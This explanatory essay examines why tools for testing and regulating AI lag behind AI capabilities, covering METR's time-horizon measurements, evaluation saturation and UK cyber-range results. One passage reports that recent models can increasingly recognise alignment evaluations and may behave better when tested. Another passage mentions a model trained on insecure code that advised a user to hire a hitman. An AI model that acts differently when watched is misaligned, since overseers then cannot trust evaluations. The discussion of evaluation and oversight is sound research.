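# Why the tools for regulating AI lag behind AI capabilities

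## What regulatory technology is and why it is said to lag

Regulatory technology is any method, software, hardware or procedure for measuring, monitoring or controlling how well a regulated product or company meets a public requirement. Examples include crash tests for cars and clinical trials for drugs. The equivalents for artificial intelligence (AI) are new. They include evaluations, which are structured tests of what a system can do or how it behaves, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or cause harm. AI developers release markedly more capable systems within months of the last ones, but the tools that a public authority would need to check those systems develop more slowly.

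People usually explain this sort of lag by slow law-making. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) also attribute it to private investors, who fund AI development but put very little money into the means of regulating it, and they argue that governments cannot make up the difference by hiring engineers. Gillian Hadfield is a scholar of law and economics. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models).

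### Three meanings of the term

The phrase "regulatory technology" is older than the debate about AI. The economist Paul Joskow used it in 1974 to include the organisations, procedures and rules through which a regulator works. For example, a commission that holds hearings on what an electricity company may charge can improve its regulatory technology by changing the procedure, without any new machines.

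In finance, "regulatory technology" was shortened to "RegTech" and came to mean software. Hadfield and Clark quote a definition from the legal scholar Douglas Arner and colleagues that covers the use of technology, chiefly information technology, for monitoring, reporting and compliance. After the 2008 crisis, banks bought such software to automate their reporting. Some supervisors hoped to have their own. In 2014 the Bank of England's chief economist, Andy Haldane, described a "dream" of following the world's flow of funds in close to real time on a Star Trek-like bank of monitors. RegTech of this kind turns existing written rules into code.

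Hadfield and Clark define regulatory technology more broadly than RegTech, including hardware, risk-assessment tools, complaint procedures, red-teaming protocols and benchmarks. They also want it to solve a harder problem. Government would set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and regulatory technology would be used to determine what a car must do to achieve it. For instance, a regulator might collect data from the vehicles and use machine learning to identify driving behaviour that pushes the risk of an accident past a threshold. Regulatory technology in this sense includes two methods that AI companies already apply to their own products, red-teaming and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers.

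Some of this technology would itself be AI. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) says that monitoring AI systems would almost certainly require AI, and *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) repeats the point in the phrase "AI to regulate AI". The reason is mainly scale, since a widely used model produces far more text, on far more subjects, than any staff of inspectors could read.

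### Why a rule needs a tool

Hadfield and Clark draw a contrast with toy regulation. The Government of Canada's *Toys Regulations* (2011) require the fabric covering of a doll or plush toy to have a "flame spread time" of more than seven seconds. Health Canada (2012) explains in a guide for manufacturers that the aim is to keep children away from materials that catch fire and burn rapidly. "Rapidly" is hardly more exact than "fair", but a test makes it exact. A technician holds a strip of the fabric at 45 degrees and touches a flame to it, and the toy fails if the strip ignites within 1 second and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in 7 seconds or less.

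Getting that number takes a lot of equipment, which the regulations describe in two schedules. The technician cuts five strips, each 51 by 152 millimetres, from whichever part of the covering burns fastest. Fabric with a flame-retardant finish is washed first. The technician brushes up any pile, dries the strips in an oven (30 minutes at 105°C is enough) and clamps them one at a time inside a draught-proof metal chamber. A butane flame 16 millimetres long, from a jet built around a hypodermic needle, touches the strip for one second, and a stopwatch starts. A cotton sewing thread runs across the strip 127 millimetres from the flame. When the fire burns through the thread, a weight drops and stops the watch. If one of the five strips fails, the technician tests five more, and the toy fails if two of the ten strips do.

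This detail means that a manufacturer can run the test before shipping, an inspector can run it again afterwards, and they should get much the same result if both follow the schedule. Seven seconds is still a judgement about how much risk to accept, and another government could have chosen five or ten, but a public authority made that judgement and anyone can read it.

If a law requires only that AI software for screening job applicants be "fair", a developer cannot tell which measure of fairness to build for, and an inspector cannot tell which to check. Suppose that 100 people apply from each of two groups, and that 50 in group A and 30 in group B have the skills for the job. Software that judges every applicant correctly will select 50 from group A and 30 from group B, so it selects group A at a much higher rate. Software that must select both groups at the same rate, say 40 from each,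 has to reject ten qualified people in group A and accept ten unqualified people in group B. Either result could be called fair. Statisticians have proposed many other measures, and no system can satisfy them all, as Hadfield and Clark point out.

Hadfield and Clark call this the *technical deficit*, the lack of concrete, testable requirements telling AI developers what a legal duty demands. They find that "explainable" and "robust" lack such requirements too. Other kinds of software have them. Makers of aircraft software, for example, can show that they meet US aviation rules by following a detailed industry standard called DO-178C. Numerical requirements can also be set for chatbots. A Chinese standard for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, calls for banks of test questions. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than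 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. Hadfield and Clark add that the standard's effect on the quality and cost of Chinese systems is still unknown.

Somebody has to choose such numbers. The other half of their diagnosis is the *democratic deficit*, their name for leaving value-laden choices about AI to private bodies that do not answer to the public. They do not object to private expertise in general. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, worked out safety standards for the steam boilers that had been exploding on American riverboats, and everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. But people disagree about what counts as discrimination, and in other parts of the economy courts and specialised regulators settle such disputes. Hadfield argues that the two deficits are related. Governments know that they cannot write the technical requirements themselves, so they leave the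 job to industry and its standards committees, which then decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Late laws and missing tools

The *pacing problem* is the delay between technological change and the law's response to it. Hadfield and Clark take the idea from the legal scholar Gary Marchant's 2011 work, though the delay itself is as old as regulation. Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, an article for actuaries, explains that part of the delay is deliberate. Regulators wait for a technology to mature because an early rule may stifle it or address a product that later fails. Officials then spend months or years on a draft before the public comments. Margan uses the "Collingridge dilemma" to describe the drawback of waiting. While a technology is new, it is easy to control but nobody can foresee its harms, and by the time the harms are plain, people depend on it and it is hard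 to control.

A legislature can end this kind of delay by passing an AI law, but it may still have no means of enforcing it. Something similar happened in the United States in October 2023, when President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of very large models to report their red-teaming results to the government. The order came quickly by the standards of rule-making, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but it did not specify which tests to run. Hadfield's explanation is that there were no settled methods to specify, because red-teaming is largely improvised and keeps changing as the models change. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

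Or suppose that a new statute forbids chatbots from encouraging users to harm themselves. An auditor can send worrying messages to the chatbot and read the replies. Hadfield notes that this can be done from outside the company, but it gives an incomplete picture. An inspector who buys a teddy bear can examine the whole product, but the auditor does not learn how often real users send such messages, or which filters and training produced the replies. The auditor also cannot easily tell whether the company changed the model after the audit.

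How badly a law needs a tool depends on the type of regulation:

- *Prescriptive* regulation lays down specific behaviour, equipment or processes. The Government of Canada, for example, bans celluloid in every toy except the ping-pong ball. To write such a rule, the authority must know which materials or methods are dangerous.
- *Performance-based* regulation sets the result and leaves the method open. The flame test works this way, since a toymaker may use any fabric that burns slowly enough, and it depends entirely on having a way to measure the result.
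- *Management-based* regulation requires a company to assess its own risks and to draw up a plan for managing them. An authority can check that the plan exists, and that the company follows it, without any agreed measure of how safe the product is.

Nearly all current AI regulation is management-based in Hadfield and Clark's classification. Examples include the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to run a risk-management system, and the voluntary framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A government can write this type of rule before anyone has invented a way to test the AI systems themselves.

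### How the argument developed

Clark and Hadfield wrote the first version as a preprint in December 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Clark was then at OpenAI, and Hadfield listed affiliations with OpenAI, the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute (an AI research institute) and a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley. They described controlling AI as a technical problem comparable to building it, and observed that private investors were paying mainly for the building. By figures they called coarse, the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in 2017, while Google's parent company Alphabet spent $16.5 billion on research and development. Public agencies designed most regulation, with budgets set by politics and people who had little training in computing.

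The preprint also proposed making AI companies buy oversight from private bodies that the government licenses, a remedy Clark and Hadfield have kept ever since. They suggested that OpenAI's own safety and policy team could become a start-up in the new market.

By April 2023 Clark had moved to Anthropic, while Hadfield still listed Toronto, the Vector Institute and OpenAI as affiliations. In their second paper, they reversed the order of their names and organised the case around the technical and democratic deficits. The earlier discussion had mostly concerned new harms, such as biased software. Hadfield and Clark now argued more broadly that AI disrupts regulation itself, because a general-purpose technology turns up in every field that already has rules. Their example was health care, where the rules developed without AI in mind.

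The full article appeared in the law journal *Jurimetrics* in 2026. Hadfield was then at Johns Hopkins University and the Vector Institute, and Clark was still at Anthropic, so Clark has worked at every stage for a company that the proposal would regulate. Hadfield and Clark added the toy test and a worked example about red-teaming models for their usefulness in making biological weapons. They also stated their motive more bluntly than before, saying that society needs a market incentive to invest in regulating AI that matches the incentive to invest in AI.

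In a 2026 perspective for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Hadfield regards the pacing problem as well understood and focuses instead on a "knowledge problem" that she considers new. Earlier technologies relied on public science and published patents, or came in objects that a government laboratory could buy and take apart. The companies that build frontier models keep most knowledge about them as trade secrets, and universities cannot afford to train comparable models to study themselves.

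### The argument in four claims

Across these versions the reasoning comes down to four claims.

1. **Enforcement needs tools.** A legal duty binds a developer only when somebody can determine whether a particular system meets it. For toys, Canada has a flame, a thread and a stopwatch. For "fair", "robust" or "subject to human oversight", the laws so far supply no agreed equivalent.

2. **The tools need costly research.** Better drafting will not produce them. Hadfield compares AI with medicines, where drug developers can draw on established science both for which risks to look for and for how to run the trial. No such science yet exists for AI, so somebody has to build it, and that takes money, engineers and, in many cases, access to the models and to the way companies make them.

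3. **Private capital does not fund that research for public ends.** The claim allows that AI companies do spend money on safety methods, some of them sophisticated. But managers and boards decide what those methods should achieve, and Hadfield and Clark consider these corporate goals only loosely connected to public ones. An outside investor, for their part, has little reason to pay for a better test while no law obliges anyone to buy it.

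4. **Government cannot replace that capital by hiring.** Public agencies struggle to compete for top engineers. Hadfield and Clark go further and argue that winning that competition would not be enough, because engineers on the public payroll would lack the incentives and the support that invention requires. "This is just not what the public sector is good at," they write. Hadfield's later point about secrecy gives a separate reason for the same conclusion, since an expert who joins the civil service does not bring along access to the companies' models.

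The case for a new market in oversight depends on all four. If good tests were cheap to develop, a public laboratory could produce them on an ordinary budget. If the companies' own safety research already served public ends, governments could write its results into law.

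## How the two speeds can be compared

To say that regulatory technology lags behind AI is to compare two rates of progress, but only AI progress has a widely used measure. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of tasks the best models can complete and how fast that length is growing. Nobody publishes an accepted series like this for regulatory tools, so their progress has to be judged from indirect signs.

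### How METR measures capability

METR's unit is the *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that an AI model succeeds at 50% of the time. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because it was hard to tell what a benchmark score meant for real work.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. The human time for a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts. METR then gives the task to an AI agent, which is a model fitted with software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. The agent gets six separate runs at each task, about 1,000 runs in all, and reviewers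 check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. In simplified form the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Suppose that h is 2 hours and β is 1. The agent then has an 80 per cent chance at a 30-minute task and a 20 per cent chance at an 8-hour one.

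A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, not, as people often assume, how long it can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50 per cent success rate is an average across tasks. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the agent always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

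*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the horizon's doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Those two figures imply a slightly slower pace, a little under five doublings in twenty months, but they come from different sets of tasks.

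METR's earlier estimates of the doubling time were longer, starting at about seven months. After revising its tasks in January, METR (2026) estimated 196.5 days over all years and 130.8 days for models released since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on that revision, put the current pace at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the predicted slowdown had not begun by November.

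The human times are a weak point because METR often has only a few attempts at a task and sometimes has to use an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), tests how much this uncertainty affects the results. Counting the attempts in which people failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. That makes sense because an error that inflates all the human times by the same factor inflates every model's horizon equally, so the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which would change the trend.

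### Pretraining loss

METR has also analysed a measure that involves no tasks. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, a stage called pretraining. *Pretraining loss* is the model's average error when predicting text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5 and measured on code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

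The "seven" is a rough estimate. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, gives METR's range as four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. It adds that two indices combining many capability tests, one from METR and one from the research organisation Epoch AI, show no break at the same date. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of improvements at once. If so, the steep line reflects a company catching up, and it may not last.

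Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Capability can therefore rise while loss stays the same, so a sevenfold speed-up in loss is no evidence of a sevenfold speed-up in capability.

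Different capabilities speed up at different times. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of its four measures at about the time developers introduced "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The fourth measure, based on a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Recent training has not focused on that setting.

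### Growth while a rule is in preparation

Suppose that a regulator takes T months to make a rule and that the time horizon doubles every d months. While the regulator works, the horizon grows by

growth factor = 2^(T/d)

With T = 24 and d = 3.6, the length of task that models can do doubles 6.67 times, growing by a factor of about 100. If the best model could do a one-hour task when drafting began, its successors can do a 100-hour task, or two and a half weeks of full-time work, when the rule comes out. With the older doubling time of 7 months, task length doubles 3.43 times and grows by a factor of about 11. The middle column below uses METR's January 2026 estimate of about 4.3 months for models since 2023.

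| Time to make the rule | d = 7 months | d = 4.3 months | d = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 7 | 10 |
| 24 months | 11 | 48 | 100 |
| 36 months | 35 | 330 | 1,000 |

Growth is exponential in the drafting time T, so a regulator that halves T reduces the growth factor during drafting to its square root. At the current pace, the growth would be tenfold instead of a hundredfold. Long projections are also unreliable, because a modest change in the doubling time d greatly changes the result after three years.

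A model that can complete tasks a hundred times longer than another model can is not a hundred times better. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the time horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that such multiples mean anything. Each degree on a temperature scale is the same size, but AI capability has no scale with equal units. Test results can rank models but cannot establish how many times better one is than another.

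A time horizon also doesn't measure risk or how hard a model is to regulate. A chatbot with a very short horizon could encourage a distressed user to self-harm in a conversation of a few minutes, while a model with a 27-hour horizon might be used to rewrite accounting software. Canada's flame test for toys would work on a fabric that nobody has invented yet, because it measures how the fabric burns, and a ban on encouraging self-harm means the same thing whatever the model's horizon. Growth in capability mainly threatens tests and safeguards designed for a particular generation of models, such as a set of hacking exercises that a safe model is supposed to fail.

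### Measuring the tools of regulation

In *Measuring Regulatory Performance* (2012), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese distinguishes between what regulators do, whether companies comply, and whether the problem gets smaller. With toy safety, for example, the activity is writing a flame test and inspecting shops, compliance is the share of toys that pass, and the outcome is the number of children with burns. If the test checks the wrong thing, a country can do well on activity and compliance while children still get burned.

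One possible measure for AI is the number of years between a law and a usable test for it. This is easy to explain and uses the same unit as a doubling time. But many legal duties have no test yet, and an average that leaves them out will understate the delay. President Biden's 2023 order on red-teaming lasted about fifteen months without a settled set of tests, and the European Union's AI Act has had to wait for technical standards. Even with complete data, the measure would show only when tests became available, not how many companies ran them or how many people were better off as a result.

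METR's work allows one small comparison, because it provides dates for both the models' progress and the development of tests. In January 2026, METR acknowledged that its suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do, and it made harder tests a priority. By May, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Results on harder tasks appeared in November, almost ten months after the January statement. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows about sixfold over that period. Running the evaluation on a new model typically takes a week or two, so most of the delay came from building the tasks. This is a single case, and METR was not trying to satisfy any law.

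Another possible measure is the share of named risks that have an agreed test. The denominator could be the 14 dimensions of responsible AI listed in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual collection of statistics on AI. Zweifel-Keegan reproduces the list in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy and AI-governance association IAPP. It runs from privacy and fairness to security, human oversight and environmental sustainability. People's understanding of how to measure these dimensions varies widely. The share would also depend on arbitrary choices, because anyone could change it by splitting "safety" into five separate risks, and a simple count gives environmental sustainability the same weight as security. The number of risks with an agreed test is also uncertain. Fairness, for example, has many competing measures, and whether it has an agreed test depends on who has to agree.

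A test can exist, and a model can pass it, without the outcome improving. A summary in METR's *Notes* describes a November 2026 study in which AI agents investigated 19 evaluations of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that recognises an alignment evaluation may behave better during it than in use. Elham Tabassi, a measurement specialist at the Brookings Institution, raised the same worry at an event on the AI Index and added that most evaluation methods came from the physical world, where the thing being tested stays the same.

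The AI Index also has some governance figures of its own, which Zweifel-Keegan reports:

- The share of businesses with no policy on responsible AI fell from 24 to 11 per cent in 2025.
- Jobs in AI governance grew by 17 per cent.
- Two major databases recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024.
- Almost every leading developer publishes detailed results on capability benchmarks, but few publish results on most of the 14 responsible-AI dimensions.

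The figures on policies and jobs measure activity, mostly by businesses that use AI. A company can adopt a policy without being able to test the system it bought. The incident count is the closest of these measures to an outcome. It rose by 55 per cent, but it would also rise if more people used AI or if journalists reported more of its failures. In the same index, the share of organisations reporting *fewer* incidents went up by 8 percentage points. Both can be true because the incident databases cover the world, while the survey covers only the firms that answered it. The published benchmark results come closest to measuring regulatory technology because they show which tests developers run and disclose, but they also don't show whether a system that scored well went on to cause less harm.

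Stanford's summary of the index describes a "widening gap" between what AI can do and how prepared people are to manage it. The figures are consistent with that description but do not measure the gap, because a 17 per cent rise in governance jobs cannot be subtracted from a tenfold rise in the time horizon. The evidence supports the weaker claim that capability on checkable software tasks has been doubling in months, while useful tests for many legal duties have taken years or do not yet exist.

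METR's November update also included a task close to building regulatory technology. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. However, the newest models reached "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. So far, AI has improved faster at work that METR can score automatically than at designing evaluations.

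### Invention or adoption

All of this assumes that regulators have to keep up with what AI can do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject that assumption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products. Benchmarks measure progress in invention, but harm and benefit mostly come with adoption, which moves at the speed at which people and organisations change. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around electric motors. A widely used program for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. In the summer of 2024, about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, yet it assisted with at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

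Where mistakes can be serious, existing rules slow adoption further. Medical-device law and the fear of lawsuits, for example, keep a hospital from using a new diagnostic model the week it appears. This gives regulators time to watch early uses, see what goes wrong and write tests for real products. On this view, the growth formula gives a very different answer. If the use of AI in some field doubles every two years, and a rule takes two years, then use will have doubled by the time the rule arrives, and the hundredfold rise in the time horizon is irrelevant.

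Some of the 2026 evidence supports them. METR found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass the automatic tests in a popular benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google published on work inside their own companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. METR acknowledges that real work is messier than its tasks. If workplace capability trails the benchmarks by that much, adoption in the wider economy should trail them further.

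Hadfield explicitly disagrees with the "normal technology" view. She does not believe that ordinary legal methods will be enough for transformative AI if it develops as the people building and funding it expect. One reason is that scientists do not understand why the models work, so a regulator cannot predict their behavior from known principles. She gives the example of a model that researchers trained on insecure computer code. It learned to write such code, as expected, but it also advised a user who was disappointed in their spouse to hire a hitman. Hadfield also expects autonomous agents that buy, sell and make decisions, for which legal systems have no category yet. This answers Narayanan and Kapoor only in part, because slow adoption would still give a regulator extra years to study such models. Her stronger reply is that those years would help little if the regulator cannot see what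 the companies see, because watching products in use reveals a problem only after it has reached the public.

The assumption of slow adoption is weakest inside AI companies, which can use a model before anyone outside can buy it. METR found in a June 2026 progress report that AI agents were already doing significant engineering work inside these companies. Where progress was easy to check, the agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, though they were much weaker at strategic judgement. According to an Anthropic figure cited by METR, the company's contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), noted that Anthropic's charts include internal models from August, September and November 2026 that the company had not released by early December. By then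 the August model was more than three months old, which is about as long as the time horizon takes to double.

It is harder to establish whether this internal use speeds up AI development. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably driven much of that acceleration but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders cannot easily check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since proposed publishing how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing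 power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company. If published regularly, these figures would be the first public series on internal adoption, although for now the company chooses and supplies them.

Evidence on adoption elsewhere is patchier. The fall in the share of businesses without an AI policy suggests that AI has reached more of them, but it does not show how many hours people use it or how much depends on the results. A regulator of hiring software or medical devices can probably rely on the slower pace of adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because the harm grows with the number of employers or hospitals that buy the product. Someone who wants to break into computer networks needs only one capable model, so the time available to regulators runs from that model's release, regardless of how widely businesses use AI. When agents work inside a frontier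 developer, the time runs from the day the company first uses the model, which a public authority may not know.

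## Why tests for AI are hard to build and soon outdated

Regulators need a test that works, even when they have years to spare. The officials who wrote Canada's flame test knew how fire behaves on fabric and could buy any doll they wanted to test. People who write tests for AI models have no comparable science to rely on, often cannot examine the whole product, and cannot list the situations in which customers will use it. If they build a good test, the next generation of models may pass it on the first attempt.

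### Learned behaviour

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules that turn data into a result. Hadfield points out that even when such a program is very complex, like an aircraft's autopilot, engineers can predict what it will do and trace a failure to code somebody wrote. In machine learning, people write only the learning procedure. A computer applies it to a large body of data, adjusting the numbers inside the model by trial and error until the model does well at an objective such as predicting the next word.

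Hadfield and Clark describe a simple model that predicts from age, gender and credit score whether someone will repay a loan. It consists of four numbers, one for each of the three facts and a constant. An inspector can read them and see whether the model rates women lower than men of the same age and credit score. If it does, the lender can change the number for gender. A large language model has billions or even trillions of numbers, and an inspector can't easily find the ones responsible for a bad answer.

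This makes faults hard to repair as well as to find. Google's photo software once labelled Black people as gorillas. When Clark and Hadfield wrote about the case in 2019, the company's only solution had been to remove "gorilla" from the available labels, which stopped the insult but did not correct whatever the software had learned wrongly.

A laboratory can crash one car and draw conclusions about thousands of others because the factory builds them alike and engineers understand the physics. They know how the energy of a collision rises with speed, for instance, so they can use a result at one speed to estimate what would happen at slightly higher or lower speeds. AI testers have much less basis for generalizing from one case to similar ones. Rewording a question may change the answer, and nobody would have guessed that the model trained on insecure code would recommend a hitman. Hadfield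 notes that the same training methods produce unexpected capabilities when companies apply them on a larger scale, and that scientists do not know why. An aircraft engineer can test a small wing in a wind tunnel and calculate how the full-size one will behave, but AI testers may learn little about a large language model by testing a small one.

Something can be tested well even if nobody fully understands how it works. Doctors have prescribed some drugs for decades without a full account of why they work. Clinical trials test such drugs by randomly assigning patients to the drug or a placebo, and statisticians can calculate in advance how many patients are needed. Testing AI should be easier in some ways, since a model can answer ten thousand questions overnight without putting a patient at risk, but it is hard to choose the questions. A trial of a blood-pressure drug enrols people with high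 blood pressure because they are the ones who will take it, whereas nobody can define the users of a general-purpose model so precisely.

### An open-ended list of uses

Before ChatGPT, regulators mostly discussed AI systems that did one job, such as telling malignant tumours from benign ones. A tester could collect scans with known diagnoses and count the system's mistakes. The same approach fails for a model that drafts contracts, tutors children and writes software. Hadfield and Clark argue that the engineers of such a model "cannot possibly anticipate and test" all the ways people could use it. Businesses that build products on the model know more about their own customers, but they did not design the model and may not foresee how it will go wrong.

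The flame test needs at most ten strips of fabric, but the number of cases in an AI test grows quickly even within a single use. Suppose an auditor wants to know how a chatbot treats distressed users and varies six things: the user's age, the language, the source of the distress, how openly the user mentions self-harm, the length of the conversation and the time of day. Ten options for each make 10⁶, or a million, different conversations. A computer could run them all, but someone or something would have to judge the replies, and the list would still omit anything the auditor had not thought of.

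One answer is to regulate the uses of AI and not the underlying model. The European Commission took this approach in its original 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which Hadfield describes as modelled on product safety. This leaves much less to test. Hiring software, for example, raises a limited number of questions, and an authority can write tests for them. But a flaw in one widely used model will appear in thousands of products at once, and the businesses selling them may be unable to correct it. Hadfield therefore compares these models with electricity, which governments regulate directly in addition to regulating appliances.

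Comparing language models to the electricity grid provides a good argument for regulating the models, but it also shows what testers lack. A kettle designer can rely on the grid to supply a known voltage at a known frequency. Nobody has found a similarly short list of properties that would make a language model safe to build on.

Hadfield and Clark add that developers often aim for performance beyond that of any human. Such performance is also hard to grade. An examiner can check a model's arithmetic, but may be unable to tell whether its medical recommendation is brilliant or dangerous if no doctor would have thought of it.

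### What outsiders cannot see

An auditor who uses a chatbot through its public interface sees only the messages that go in and out. In between, the company may send the message to one of several models, add its own instructions, and filter the reply. If the chatbot refuses to help with a weapon, the auditor cannot easily tell whether the model has learned to refuse or a separate filter caught the request. A separate filter offers no protection if someone obtains the model without it. Hadfield also mentions the more basic problem that the auditor may not know which model answered.

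A company can retrain a chatbot's model after an audit without changing the chatbot's name or appearance. A law could require companies to give every version a fixed identifier and keep old versions available for inspection. This would cost fairly little, but an outsider could not confirm compliance from the chatbot's replies alone.

Some companies publish a trained model's *weights*, the numbers that make it up, so anyone with suitable computers can run the model and look inside it. Hadfield observes that even these companies usually keep their training methods and data secret, and that some, such as the French developer Mistral, do not publish their most advanced models. University researchers cannot get around this secrecy by training their own frontier models, because training one costs tens of millions of dollars and running it adds to the cost. They also lack the records of millions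 of real conversations that would show how people use a model and how it responds.

Better access helps, but its limits are clear from METR's assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic. The company redacted most of the key evidence. Their agreement let METR disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether a finding depended on it. METR could also publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it added a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see METR's conclusions but cannot check most of the reasoning behind them.

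METR reported that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. Publishing the evidence would let more people debate it, but they would still lack the science needed to interpret it.

### Tests that new models exhaust

Once the best models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, their scores bunch together at the top, and the test can no longer distinguish between them or measure further progress. Researchers call this *saturation*. Lee (2026) warned in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that even the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

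The best evidence from a public authority is in computer security. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, builds *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks for measuring how well a model can attack. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, so more than one company had made the advance.

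The AI Security Institute then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitated a well-secured company network. Earlier ranges had contained a weak point for the model to find, but the designers put none into this one. The aim was to find out whether a model could get in on its own under those conditions, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

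*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the cyber test Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it in all 12 runs, using a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 runs that finished, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. An even older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

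These results do not mean that a member of the public could do the same to a real company. The institute had OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. Switching off the safeguards was sensible for measuring capability, because safeguards can fail. The lack of defenders and the setup error are more serious limitations because they make it hard to say how the models would fare against an alert company, although GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that the task was not trivial.

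In Zero Energy, scores jumped from no successes to only successes, with no tested model in between. This should worry a regulator because a gradual rise would have given some warning.

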